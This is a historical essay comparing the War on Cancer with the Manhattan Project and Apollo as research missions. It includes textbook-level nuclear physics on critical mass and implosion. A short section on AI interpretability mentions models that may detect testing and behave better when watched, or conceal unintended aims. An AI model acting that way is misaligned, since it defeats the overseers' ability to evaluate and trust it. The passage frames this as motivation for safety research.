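# The War on Cancer and Research Missions Launched Before the Science Was Ready

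## What it means to launch a research mission before the science is ready

In the summer of 1971 the United States Congress was debating a large, centrally planned programme to cure cancer. Its supporters compared it with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and with Apollo, which had landed astronauts on the Moon two years earlier. Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University who worked on cancer viruses, doubted the comparison. That July, TIME's *The Politics of Cancer* quoted him as saying that an attempt at a cure so soon might be comparable to "trying to land a man on the moon" without knowing Newton's laws of motion. Later writers often repeat the remark with slight changes. Bunk's *Richard Nixon’s War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden’s New Push*, for example, refers to the laws of gravity instead and omits the cautious "might be".

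Spiegelman's point was that money and management can speed up engineering but cannot produce a discovery on demand. An engineer can use Newton's laws of motion and gravitation to calculate how much thrust a rocket needs and when its engines must fire, before anyone has built it. A manager can then divide the project into parts, give each part to a different firm, set dates, and spend more on whichever part falls behind. Without those laws, a programme with more money could launch more rockets, and its engineers might learn something from each crash, but nobody could say how many crashes lay ahead or whether a rocket was the right machine.

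Sidney Farber, a well-known cancer researcher in Boston, had taken the opposite view. A full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in December 1969 quoted him saying that the country lacked "only the will" and the kind of money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. President Richard Nixon adopted the comparison in January 1971, when he asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research. A few weeks later, in a message to Congress on health, he conceded much of Spiegelman's argument in advance. Nixon wrote that the space programme had faced a technological challenge, whereas most medical research still needed scientific breakthroughs, which "often cannot be forced" by spending. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the law that came out of the debate, quotes both passages. Nixon still argued that cancer research was the field best placed to benefit from a lot of new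 money, because results had begun to come in quickly. He and Spiegelman therefore agreed that discoveries were still missing but disagreed about how near they were.

### Kinds of research and ways of paying for it

In mission-oriented research, a funder organises work to reach a stated practical goal, often by a stated date. Scientists do basic research to understand how something works, and their funders do not require an application. The same experiment can serve both purposes, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which experiments a mission will need.

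A discovery from 1970 shows why such missions are hard to plan. Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin and David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, that certain viruses use to copy their genetic material from RNA into DNA. Most biologists had assumed that such copying ran only from DNA to RNA. Some of these viruses cause tumours in animals, so cancer researchers took up the finding within days. According to Newsweek's February 1971 report *The War on Cancer*, Temin had suspected something similar for more than six years but had not been believed, while Baltimore was looking for a different enzyme when he found this one. A planner who relied on the accepted view in 1965 would have had little reason to commission the search.

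Research agencies pay for work mainly through grants and contracts. A grant funds a project that a scientist proposes and other scientists judge, while a contract funds work that the agency itself specifies. Contracts suit an agency that knows what it needs and can describe it. If the agency does not know which approach will work, its specification is a guess, and grants at least spread the guessing among many people.

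As Rettig recounts, Robert Marston, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the parent agency of the National Cancer Institute, argued in a December 1970 memorandum that the basic lack was "fundamental knowledge of life processes", which better development work or central coordination would not supply. He favoured generous use of grants, and warned that doubling the budget in a single year would overload the available laboratories and experts and yield less than it should. Marston had an institutional interest, since the proposal before the Senate would have taken cancer research away from his agency. But Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, made a similar case in public two months later, telling an audience of medical educators that no one could predict which parts of biology would prove vital.

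### What cancer is

Cells in the human body divide to replace those that die, and normally stop when a tissue has enough of them. The biologist J. Michael Bishop, who later helped trace cancer genes to normal cells, put the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime at about 10,000 trillion. Cancer begins when a cell and its descendants escape the controls on division and keep dividing, usually until they form a lump, or tumour. They invade the tissue around them, and some travel through the blood or lymph to distant organs and start new tumours there. Surgery fails mainly because of this spread, since surgeons can remove only the cancer they can find. Doctors today distinguish more than a hundred kinds of cancer by the organ and type of cell in which the disease starts. Newsweek put the figure at nearly 200 in 1971, and the specialists it consulted already saw no prospect of a single cure,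 because the various cancers have different causes and need different treatments.

### Three meanings of "ready"

A field can be ready for a mission in some respects but not in others, and people who disagree about whether it is ready may be thinking of different respects.

Spiegelman was thinking of governing theory, the established laws or mechanisms from which engineers can predict whether a design will work. Cancer researchers in 1971 had no such theory. They knew that radiation, certain chemicals and, at least in animals, viruses could cause cancer, and they supposed that all of these did so by altering the cell's DNA. But they could not name the genes involved or say what those genes did in a healthy cell, so a chemist who wanted to design a drug against the process had no description of it to work from.

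Readiness can also mean being able to build and test the parts. Rocket engineers can run an engine on a stand before they trust a crew to it. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a drug or a radiation machine that doctors can try on animals and then on patients, and here cancer research was further along than Spiegelman's remark suggests. Researchers were screening some 15,000 compounds a year, and doctors had about 30 drugs that could shrink tumours. William Gray, a Newsweek correspondent with advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes, was one of the people who benefited. In 1967 doctors at the National Cancer Institute gave him four drugs together, including a relative of mustard gas, when most of their colleagues hesitated to combine even two. His fever broke within a day of the first injections, and when he wrote his account he had been free of the disease for almost three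 years.

None of this required a theory of how a lymph cell becomes malignant. Most of the drugs then in use interfered with the making of DNA, so they killed dividing cells, including healthy ones. Doctors found by trial which combinations patients could survive and which tumours responded. The drugs worked least well on tumours in which few cells were dividing at any one time, and there were not yet equally effective drugs for solid tumours, such as those of the breast. Still, the method saved lives, so the lack of a theory does not by itself rule out practical progress.

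Success is also harder to recognise in cancer treatment than in building a bomb or bringing a crew home. Doctors have to wait, because a patient who seems well may relapse. Gray noted that five more years had to pass before anyone could honestly call his treatment a cure. Survival figures also depend heavily on which patients are counted. The article that carried his story reported that half of the children with acute leukaemia were alive five years after drug treatment, but it also included a National Cancer Institute chart that put five-year survival in acute leukaemia at 2 per cent. The chart probably covered adults as well as children, and patients who had fallen ill before the newer treatments came in.

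Shorter tests give quicker answers but can mislead, as Spiegelman's work shows. After Temin's announcement, he looked for the new enzyme in about 120 leukaemia patients. Its activity was greatest when the disease was most severe, and it disappeared when patients went into remission. This seemed to be evidence that a virus caused human leukaemia, and it also seemed to offer a convenient way to measure the effect of treatment. Then George Todaro of the National Cancer Institute detected the same activity in normal human tissue grown in the laboratory, which suggested that the enzyme was not necessarily a sign of either a virus or a cancer. Spiegelman continued to believe that he was close to something central about the cancer cell. If a programme had counted detections of the enzyme as steps towards a cure, its record would have looked encouraging, but its managers would have had no good way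 to judge whether the progress was real.

### Neural networks and interpretability

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the first list represents a piece of text and the last gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The numbers computed in between, called activations, depend on the input and on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of weights. Developers start with random weights, have the network predict the next word of a text, measure the error, and calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced it. Computers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, and further training favours the kinds of answer the developers want. The developers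 know the training procedure exactly and can print out every weight and activation. But they never wrote any rules for grammar, chemistry or polite conversation, so they have no rules to consult when they want to know why the model gave a particular answer.

Interpretability is the study of these internal workings. Its researchers try to establish what information particular activations carry and what steps a network takes to get from a question to an answer. People concerned with AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, want this knowledge because testers can check only the situations they think of, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. If researchers could tell from the inside whether a model was concealing something, or working towards an aim that its developers did not intend, they would have evidence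 that its answers alone cannot provide. The work is urgent because AI is developing quickly. Companies already let these systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they release more capable versions every few months. An explanation found years from now may be excellent science but too late for the decisions that companies and governments are making about these systems today. Some AI companies have therefore set interpretability safety goals with target dates.

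### The usual contrast, and why it needs checking

Many scientists would compare interpretability with earlier missions by asking whether the basic science was already in place. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) argues that large research efforts succeed when earlier generations have worked out the basic science and the remaining work is engineering. It contrasts the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the development of AIDS drugs and the Human Genome Project with Nixon's cancer campaign, which did not deliver a cure. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, made the same comparison in the centre's *Mission Possible?*, saying that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, while cancer researchers still lack some of the biology. Applied to interpretability, the contrast would suggest that a field without a governing theory should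 receive patient support for basic research and no deadlines.

The cancer half of the contrast is too simple. Casadevall and Fang credit the programme with a better understanding of the molecular causes of cancer and with new drugs that resulted. They also point out that chemists originally made AZT, the first drug against the AIDS virus, in 1964 for use against cancer. The planners also recognised the need for basic research. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel on cancer, recalled in 1995 that the panel had known it could not hope for cures without fundamental work. Schmidt was an interested party recalling events long afterwards, but Marston's memorandum of 1970, in which he praised the panel for recommending grants, partly supports him. Scientists were also more divided than Spiegelman's remark implies. David reported that leading biologists had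 told him they would choose cancer as the medical problem for a concerted effort, although he added that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years.

In hindsight, the knowledge that the Manhattan Project and Apollo started from tends to look more complete than it did to the people who had to rely on it. Physicists understood the principle of nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project began, but they still had to design a bomb, and a design can fail for reasons nobody has yet discovered. Whether the two projects were ready in Spiegelman's sense depends on what their scientists and engineers could predict when the government committed the money.

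## What was known when the Manhattan Project and Apollo began

The United States government committed itself to the atomic bomb in stages. The journal Los Alamos Science (1983) dates the decision to produce plutonium on a large scale to 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Army took over in August 1942 and created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. Apollo started on a single date in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

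### Fission and the chain reaction

In late 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and named the process fission. Nagamiya's *The Atomic Bomb* (2026) puts the energy of one fission at nearly a hundred million times what a molecule releases when paper burns. Fission also releases neutrons. By early 1940 two independent measurements had put the average at about 2.3 per fission, so one fission could in principle cause two more.

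If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles with every generation. In uranium-235, the form that splits most readily and makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, a neutron takes about ten billionths of a second to cause the next fission. A kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly 2⁸¹, so 81 doublings would split all of them in less than a millionth of a second. Almost all the energy comes in the last few generations. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) works through the example of a 60-kilogram core. After 66 generations it has released less energy than a ton of TNT, yet the metal is already expanding at ten kilometres a second. Once it has expanded by about a centimetre, too many neutrons escape and the reaction stops, so even a successful bomb splits only a small part of its uranium.

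### How much uranium a bomb needs

Neutrons escape through the surface of a piece of uranium, and a small piece loses too many for a chain reaction to grow. A larger piece has less surface in proportion to its volume. At the critical mass, fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as the piece loses them. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a theory of the critical mass in 1939. Robert Serber taught a simple version to the first arrivals at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, in April 1943. It gives the critical radius of a sphere as

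R = π √( FT / [3(ν − 1)] )

where F is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, T is the average distance before it either scatters or causes a fission, and ν is the average number of neutrons from each fission. The modern values are 17 centimetres, 3.5 centimetres and 2.6, which give a radius of 11 centimetres and a mass of 106 kilograms. That is too high, because Serber simplified what happens at the surface. A better treatment of the escaping neutrons brings the answer down to about 45 kilograms, very close to the 46 kilograms that physicists now accept for pure uranium-235.

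The theory was sound, but in 1940 nobody had measured all the numbers it needed, so Frisch and Peierls (1940) had to guess in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. They assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus caused a fission. They also assumed that the fission cross-section, the target area that the nucleus presents to a neutron, was 10 barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The modern value is about 1.2 barns. Their critical radius of 2.1 centimetres was too small by a factor of about four, and because mass rises with the cube of the radius, their critical mass of 600 grams was too small by a factor of 77.

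Underestimating the critical mass may have helped the project. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for the one-kilogram bomb they had in mind in ten days. With the correct critical mass, the plant would have needed 460 days to produce the minimum for a self-sustaining chain reaction. As Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, their paper led the British government to set up a committee, later known as MAUD, whose 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme. Their estimate of the energy released was much more accurate than their estimate of the mass. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) puts it within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs. Some of that agreement was luck, since they had calculated it for a sphere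 of 4.7 kilograms and the Hiroshima bomb held about 64.

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the committee, soon realised that 10 barns was too high for the fission cross-section of uranium-235. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, reconstructs the reasoning. The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium using neutrons with too little energy to split uranium-238, the common form. The fissions he recorded must have come from the small share of uranium-235, and allowing for that share gave a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick suspected that this was too low, because the nucleus has a geometrical area of about 1.7 barns. He also remembered that Niels Bohr expected fission cross-sections not to exceed that area. The true value lies between 0.4 and 1.7 barns.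 James Chadwick then started experiments in Liverpool to measure it properly.

Mark Chadwick also collects the estimates of the critical mass that followed:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
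| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | about 60 kg |
| Modern value | | 46 kg |

The Academy committee considered the explosion of a uranium bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be", but it could not say within a factor of 50 how much uranium the bomb needed. That quantity would determine how long the factories had to run. Mark Chadwick attributes the accuracy of the Los Alamos estimates partly to luck, since physicists had put the cross-section too high and the number of neutrons too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

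### What nobody knew in 1942

When the Army took over, nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor. The planners wanted reactors to make plutonium, an element that forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Bohr and John Wheeler had published a theory of fission in 1939, and physicists in several countries inferred from it that plutonium would split at least as readily as uranium-235. Chemists could also separate plutonium from uranium, whereas uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Researchers at Berkeley made the first traces of plutonium in the winter of 1940–41. By 1942 chemists in Chicago had purified about two millionths of a gram, and the Nagasaki bomb would need six kilograms.

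Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, almost a year after the decision to produce plutonium on a large scale. The group had stacked about 42 tonnes of uranium in about 330 tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons, making them more likely to split the scarce uranium-235. The reactor showed that a chain reaction could sustain itself and gave engineers a way to make plutonium by the kilogram.

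Another unknown was how soon neutrons emerged after each fission. Too long a delay could have ended the project, because the metal would fly apart before the chain reaction had doubled enough times. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that early experiments found a delay of less than a billionth of a second, which was short enough. The physicists knew they had to measure this delay because it appeared in their calculations. At a conference in April 1943 they listed the other quantities they needed, such as the energies of the neutrons and the ways in which nuclei scatter them. To make the measurements, they took four university accelerators apart and rebuilt them at Los Alamos. The uncertainties often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent at the start, but by 1945 they were often below 5 to 10 per cent.

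### The plutonium crisis of 1944

The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of metal into another inside a gun barrel. Each piece is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but together they are large enough. Los Alamos planned to build both uranium and plutonium bombs of this type. A shell can travel at about 1,000 metres a second, so it takes about 100 millionths of a second to cross the last 10 centimetres. For part of that time, the pieces are close enough to sustain a chain reaction but not yet fully together. If a stray neutron starts the reaction then, the heat drives the pieces apart before most of the atoms split.

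Plutonium from a reactor emits far too many neutrons for a gun-type bomb. When a neutron hits a nucleus of plutonium-239, the form that the designers wanted, the nucleus sometimes absorbs it and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, at a rate of nearly half a million splits a second in each kilogram. Reed calculates that six kilograms of plutonium containing only 1 per cent plutonium-240 would emit more than 70,000 neutrons a second. On average, seven would appear during the 100 millionths of a second that the gun needs, so the bomb would almost certainly go off too early.

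Glenn Seaborg, who had led the discovery of plutonium, anticipated this problem in about April 1943, but nobody had data to show whether he was right. Los Alamos received its first gram quantities of reactor-made plutonium in March 1944. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), experiments by the physicist Emilio Segrè cast doubt on the plutonium gun that spring, and further results confirmed the doubts in July. The laboratory stopped work on the gun on 17 July.

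The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives all round a ball of plutonium squeeze it inwards in a few millionths of a second. At 70,000 neutrons a second, an average of 0.2 stray neutrons, instead of seven, would appear during an assembly lasting three millionths of a second. Squeezing also lowers the critical mass. If the metal becomes twice as dense, neutrons travel half as far between collisions and the critical radius halves. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so at twice the density it contains a quarter of the mass. A ball that starts safely below the critical mass can therefore exceed it once squeezed, without a second piece.

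The difficulty was squeezing the ball evenly from every side. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) says many of the concepts needed for an implosion weapon were "still practically unknown" in the spring of 1944. The laboratory had given implosion low priority because the gun looked so simple, and a Department of Energy history calls implosion a "long shot" that summer. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised much of the staff around the problem. In an interview reproduced in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The "Gadget"*, he recalled that nobody was very familiar with this branch of physics. He said that on 16 July 1945, the day the Trinity test in New Mexico succeeded, it was still reasonable to suspect that some part was not in order.

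The crisis is good evidence that the scientists had to do more than carry out a known design. It also shows how useful their theory was. They abandoned the plutonium gun after measuring small samples, a year before they had enough plutonium for a bomb, and they could calculate how much faster the replacement had to be. Without the theory, they might have learned of the problem only when a finished bomb failed.

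### Money, parallel approaches and wartime urgency

General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, and Oppenheimer pursued uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time, so the failure of the plutonium gun did not threaten the uranium bomb. Groves's engineers also used three different methods to separate uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. They built plants for heavy water, which could slow the neutrons in a reactor if graphite proved unsuitable.

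In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the total cost at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. About 80 per cent went on the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), he finds that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 and estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

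The war made this spending and a good deal of waste acceptable. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested recasting the metal from the uranium bomb into several implosion bombs, which needed less of it. Groves refused because he didn't want any delay. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and only about 1.4 per cent of its uranium fissioned. Reed calls atomic bombs "a tremendous gamble" and thinks they might have played no part in ending the war if events at Los Alamos or in the Pacific had gone a little differently.

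### What Apollo's engineers could calculate

When Kennedy spoke in May 1961, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, on a short suborbital flight a few weeks earlier. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012), NASA did not really know whether it could do what he asked in the time he allowed. But its engineers could calculate the journey from Newton's laws.

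A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards. If it ejects a small fraction of its mass, it gains that same fraction of the exhaust speed. As the rocket burns propellant it becomes lighter, so each further kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = v ln(M₀ / M₁)

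Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the exhaust speed, and M₀ and M₁ are the masses of the rocket before and after the burn. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres a second and needs about 10.9 to reach the Moon, so the burn must add 3.1. The Saturn V's third stage, which made this burn, had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres a second. Dividing 3.1 by 4.1 gives 0.756, and raising e to that power gives a mass ratio, M₀/M₁, of 2.13. So 53 per cent of the mass in orbit before the burn had to be propellant.

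The same equation let engineers compare fuels. The third stage burned liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) puts hydrogen's advantage over kerosene at 40 per cent in specific impulse, a measure of performance proportional to exhaust speed. A kerosene engine would therefore have had an exhaust speed of about 2.9 kilometres a second, and each tonne sent to the Moon would have required about 1.9 tonnes of propellant. Tsiolkovsky had proposed hydrogen in 1903, but for decades nobody could produce enough of it in liquid form to use it outside the laboratory. The Aerojet company had a small hydrogen engine working by 1947, and further military and government research followed. Engineers had therefore done much of the work needed for a usable hydrogen engine before Apollo had a deadline.

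### What the rocket equation left open

Five F-1 engines, each burning three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second, had to lift the Saturn V off the ground. The rocket equation can't predict whether such an engine will work. A large engine can suffer combustion instability, in which a small pressure disturbance makes the fuel burn unevenly and the uneven burning strengthens the disturbance until it destroys the engine. Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, first tried enlarging a smaller engine's injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber, but the larger version was unstable. Early in 1961 Donald Hornig, a scientific adviser to the president, reportedly feared that the F-1 might be too big to work. Instability destroyed an engine on the test stand on 28 June 1962, and two more by the following January.

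Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, told NASA headquarters in November 1962 that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the process. Designers had to use "almost a completely empirical approach", and a solution for one engine usually did not work on another. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* notes that NASA had no way to reach the Moon without the F-1. In January 1963 the head of its human spaceflight programme asked whether to start work on a backup, but the engineers persuaded him that this would take effort away from the repair.

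Engineers solved the problem of combustion instability by trial, in about 2,000 tests. They set off small bombs inside the running engine, rather than waiting for instability to appear by chance, and measured how quickly the combustion settled. In early tests, instability lasted for more than 1.6 seconds. After engineers widened the fuel holes, adjusted the angles of the jets and rearranged the metal baffles on the injector, the engine recovered in less than a tenth of a second. NASA approved the flight version in January 1965. Two years later, Rocketdyne's William Brennan admitted that engineers still did not completely understand the causes. They had been able to make the engine reliable because they could directly measure how quickly it recovered.

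NASA also began Apollo before deciding how to land on the Moon. A single large spacecraft could fly to the surface and back, or a small lander could separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit and rejoin it afterwards. The second plan, called lunar-orbit rendezvous, saved propellant by leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in orbit. A lander has to lose and then regain an orbital speed of about 1.7 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, with an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres a second, each tonne that goes down and comes back up needs at least two tonnes of propellant. NASA could not tell from the equation whether astronauts would be able to find and join another spacecraft hundreds of thousands of kilometres from help. It chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, more than three years before two spacecraft first docked, in March 1966.

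No one knew whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. The astronomer Thomas Gold had argued in the 1950s that deep, fine dust might cover the lunar plains, and some people feared that a lander would sink. Designers had to choose the size of the lander's feet before anyone could test the surface. The Soviet probe Luna 9 landed safely in February 1966, and the American Surveyor 1 followed in June. These missions cost far less than a crewed landing and showed that the surface could support a spacecraft, which no one could have established by calculation from Earth.

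Apollo cost $24 billion, or about $180 billion in 2012 dollars, roughly six times the cost of the Manhattan Project. It employed around 400,000 people and involved some 20,000 companies, universities and government agencies. At its peak in the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a ground test.

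### How settled the science was

Craig Thompson told Memorial Sloan Kettering that NASA had all the physics it needed. That was true of the flight path and the amount of propellant, but engineers made combustion in the F-1 engine safe without fully understanding it. The science behind the bomb was even less settled. When the Army took over the project, fission had been known for less than four years, and the critical mass, the behaviour of plutonium and the method of setting off a plutonium bomb were all uncertain.

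The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a governing theory that let their leaders turn many unknowns into specific measurements. Physicists who did not know the fission cross-section of uranium-235, for example, knew why it mattered, roughly what range it lay in and which experiment would determine it. Where theory gave little help, as with implosion and combustion instability, engineers could run many trials and learn quickly whether each had worked. Both projects relied on theory and rapid testing as well as the will, money and planning that Farber later asked for in cancer research.

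In 1941 the Academy committee was confident that enough pure uranium-235 would explode. It could not know whether factories that did not yet exist would produce enough before the war ended. Historians who stress luck and urgency are describing this uncertainty about production rather than doubt about whether a bomb would work. The government reduced the production risk by paying for several methods at once.

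## The campaign for a cancer cure and the National Cancer Act, 1937–1971

Cancer doctors in 1970 had no theory like those behind the atomic bomb and Apollo, but they could already help many patients. According to Rettig, fewer than one in five patients lived for five years after treatment in 1930, and about one in three did by the late 1950s. Supporters of a national campaign could point to this progress and also to a growing problem. Cancer was becoming more common, partly because of smoking. The cancer death rate, adjusted for changes in the population's age mix, rose from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968.

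### What doctors could do in 1970

Surgery was still the most common treatment, and it worked best on tumours that doctors found early. Five years after treatment, 85 per cent of women with breast cancer were alive if the disease had not spread, but only 53 per cent if it had reached nearby tissue. For lung cancer, which is harder to detect early, the figures were 29 and 9 per cent. Surgeons had tried cutting out more tissue, but this had not raised the cure rate. Radiotherapists had made more progress, using higher doses of X-rays and narrower beams that did less damage to healthy tissue. Aggressive radiotherapy could achieve a five-year survival rate of 75 per cent in early Hodgkin's disease.

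Drugs can reach cancer cells wherever the blood carries them. This matters most in leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, because there is no single tumour to remove. In the late 1940s Sidney Farber began using antifolates to treat children with acute leukaemia. Cells need folic acid, a B vitamin, to make DNA. An antifolate resembles the vitamin closely enough to block the enzyme that processes it, so a dividing cell runs short of material for new DNA. Some of Farber's patients improved for a time, but the disease came back.

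A single drug often fails because a few cells happen to resist it. Suppose that one leukaemia cell in a million resists drug A and that, independently, one in a million resists drug B. If a child has a trillion leukaemia cells, about a million of them will survive drug A and can grow back. Only about one cell will resist both drugs. Doctors therefore began to combine drugs that attacked cells in different ways, choosing ones with different side effects so that patients could tolerate them together.

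The results were the best evidence the optimists had. Before doctors had these drugs, half of the children with acute leukaemia died within about four months. By 1970 the median survival in many clinics was three years, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of the disease. Drug combinations like the one William Gray received had also begun to produce high rates of remission in advanced Hodgkin's disease. Several rarer cancers responded to drugs as well, including choriocarcinoma, which develops from the placenta.

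Nobody could explain how a human cell becomes cancerous. Researchers had shown that viruses caused cancers in at least nine kinds of animal, from frogs to monkeys. Many expected to find a human cancer virus soon, but they had no proof of one. In 1970 a panel advising the Senate still listed the search for "specific and constant chemical differences between normal and cancer cells" as a major goal.

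The same panel suggested that cancer drugs were where drugs for infectious diseases had been in 1937, when the first effective antibacterial drugs had just appeared. The comparison was encouraging because penicillin followed within a few years. But bacteria are foreign organisms with their own chemistry. Penicillin, for example, stops them from building a cell wall, which human cells do not have. Cancer cells are human cells, and in 1970 no one knew whether they had any comparable weakness.

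### Mary Lasker and the money for medical research

Congress founded the National Cancer Institute in 1937. Ten years earlier, Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia had proposed a $5 million reward for the first person to find a cure for cancer. Almost 2,500 people wrote to him over the next year with remedies that included herbal mixtures and anointed handkerchiefs, and he decided the idea was no use. The institute later became part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and by 1970 Congress had given it a total of slightly more than $2 billion.

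Mary Lasker, a wealthy New York philanthropist, did much to keep that money coming. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021) traces her interest to a childhood visit to her family's laundress, who had breast cancer. In 1943 Lasker asked the American Society for the Control of Cancer how much it spent on research, and learned that it spent nothing. She and her husband Albert, an advertising executive who later died of cancer, brought in business people to run the society's fundraising, on the condition that a quarter of the money go to research. The organisation, which became the American Cancer Society, raised about $356,000 in 1943 and almost $4.3 million in 1945.

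Lasker then turned to Congress, where two committee chairmen, Representative John Fogarty and Senator Lister Hill, shared her aims. Each year the director of NIH presented the president's budget request to Fogarty, who then asked the heads of the institutes how much they thought they needed. They named higher figures, and Farber and other prominent doctors testified for still higher ones. Congress usually approved much more than the president had requested. The NIH budget grew from $213 million in fiscal 1957 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 1967.

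This arrangement broke down in the late 1960s. Fogarty died in 1967 and Hill retired two years later, while Congress began putting more of its health money into medical care and the training of doctors. The National Cancer Institute's appropriation hardly changed from 1968 to 1970, so inflation reduced what it could buy. One cutback ended an experiment that was a year or two from giving useful results. The institute ordered that 380 monkeys be killed, about five years after researchers had injected them with human cancer material.

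Lasker had also learned that a favourable report might not lead to the programme it recommended. In 1964 a presidential commission made up largely of her friends and associates recommended a network of centres for heart disease, cancer and stroke, including 20 for cancer. The American Medical Association feared government medicine and persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to weaken the proposal. Cancer received only 8 per cent of the resulting programme's money. By 1969 Lasker had concluded that cancer needed its own agency, like NASA.

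### The promise of a cure by 1976

Solomon Garb, the scientific director of a medical centre in Denver, had reached a similar conclusion. In a book that Lasker distributed to her friends, he urged the country to make a cure for cancer a national goal. He complained about the layers of officials above the National Cancer Institute and proposed the space agency as a model. In 1969 Garb, Lasker, Farber and others formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which had the same address as the Lasker Foundation.

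This committee paid for the advertisement in which Farber invoked the Moon landing. The advertisement was headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It also quoted Farber as saying that the country was "so close to a cure for cancer", and proposed to conquer the disease by America's 200th birthday in 1976. The campaigners chose that date for the anniversary, and neither the leukaemia results nor anything else known at the time supported it.

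Congress still adopted the date in the summer of 1970, when both houses unanimously passed a resolution declaring that "the conquest of cancer is a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Its sponsor, John Rooney, was known as one of the most severe budget cutters in the House. Rettig notes that no one in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society publicly objected to the date, and neither did scientists. They all stood to gain from the attention and would not be responsible if the country missed the deadline.

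### The Panel of Consultants

In April 1970 the Senate set up the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer to examine the state and prospects of cancer research and measures that might speed it up. Lasker had suggested such a committee to Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, and she had the largest say in choosing its 26 members. Half were doctors or scientists and the rest were lay people, including several Republican businessmen whose support would make it harder for Nixon's administration to oppose the panel's conclusions. One of these businessmen, Benno Schmidt, became chairman.

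The staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a programme to develop a new type of reactor. He wanted a detailed national plan for cancer research, and to support the idea he gave the National Cancer Institute's director, Carl Baker, a copy of the reactor programme's ten-volume plan. When the journal Science described Sweek's views that October, the scientists on the panel protested. Schmidt then removed phrases such as "centralized control" from the draft report and added a passage on the importance of freedom in basic research. One member later told Rettig that the staff had been "hot for a Manhattan Project" while the basic scientists defended individual grants, and that "we fudged the issue as a consequence."

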